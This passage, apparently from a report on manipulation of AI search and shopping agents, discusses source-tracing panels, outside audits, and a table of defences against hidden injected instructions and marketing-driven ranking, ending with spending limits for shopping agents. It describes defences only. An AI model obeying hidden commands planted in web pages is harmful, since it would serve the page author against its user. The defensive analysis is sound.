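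Some of the other proposals don't depend on publishers' honesty. A "Why this answer" panel would let users trace each claim to a passage, and another control would show an answer built from different sources. Regulators would require AI companies to explain in general terms how they select sources. Wen and colleagues argue that citations alone don't make answers open to challenge, because they don't show which pages the system left out. A second set of sources would help if users opened it, but they rarely open the citations they already have.

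The proposal for outside audits is the easiest to act on. Auditors would put the same questions to several AI products every day for two weeks, then weekly, and record which sites and brands appeared. The paper estimates a cost of roughly $50 to $300, which matches its prices for 10,000 to 30,000 searches without written answers. With answers, its table lists $73 to $975, which a university or consumer group could still afford. An audit could show that a brand had suddenly become prominent, but someone would then have to find out whether the brand had improved its product or its marketing.

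### Defences that reach ordinary marketing

Marketing text contains no telltale command that a filter could detect, so defences against it rely on checking who made a claim and whether independent sources agree.

| Defence | Against injected instructions | Against commercial optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines' spam rules | Cover hidden text and cloaking | Cover mass production and borrowed reputation, but rarely a company's own list |
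| Training models to ignore commands | Works well on recent models | No direct effect, because a claim isn't a command |
| Warning prompt | Stopped all hidden text in SearchGEO | Helps on some models and fails against well-supported claims |
| Page filter | Can search for hidden commands | Catches poor pages, at the cost of some good ones |
| Ownership check | Little use | Removes self-awarded first places until sellers use other sites |
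| Forced extra searches | Dilute the planted page | Help if the new pages come from independent authors |
| Disclosure rules | Little use, since the author is already hiding | Deter sellers whom regulators can identify |

A shopping agent can also limit the damage from claims that get past all of these defences. Its user can restrict it to returnable goods below a set price and have it ask before spending more. When it asks, it should name the seller's own page as the source of any claim that it couldn't confirm elsewhere. The user then knows that the claim comes from the seller, as a person visiting the page would from the logo at the top.
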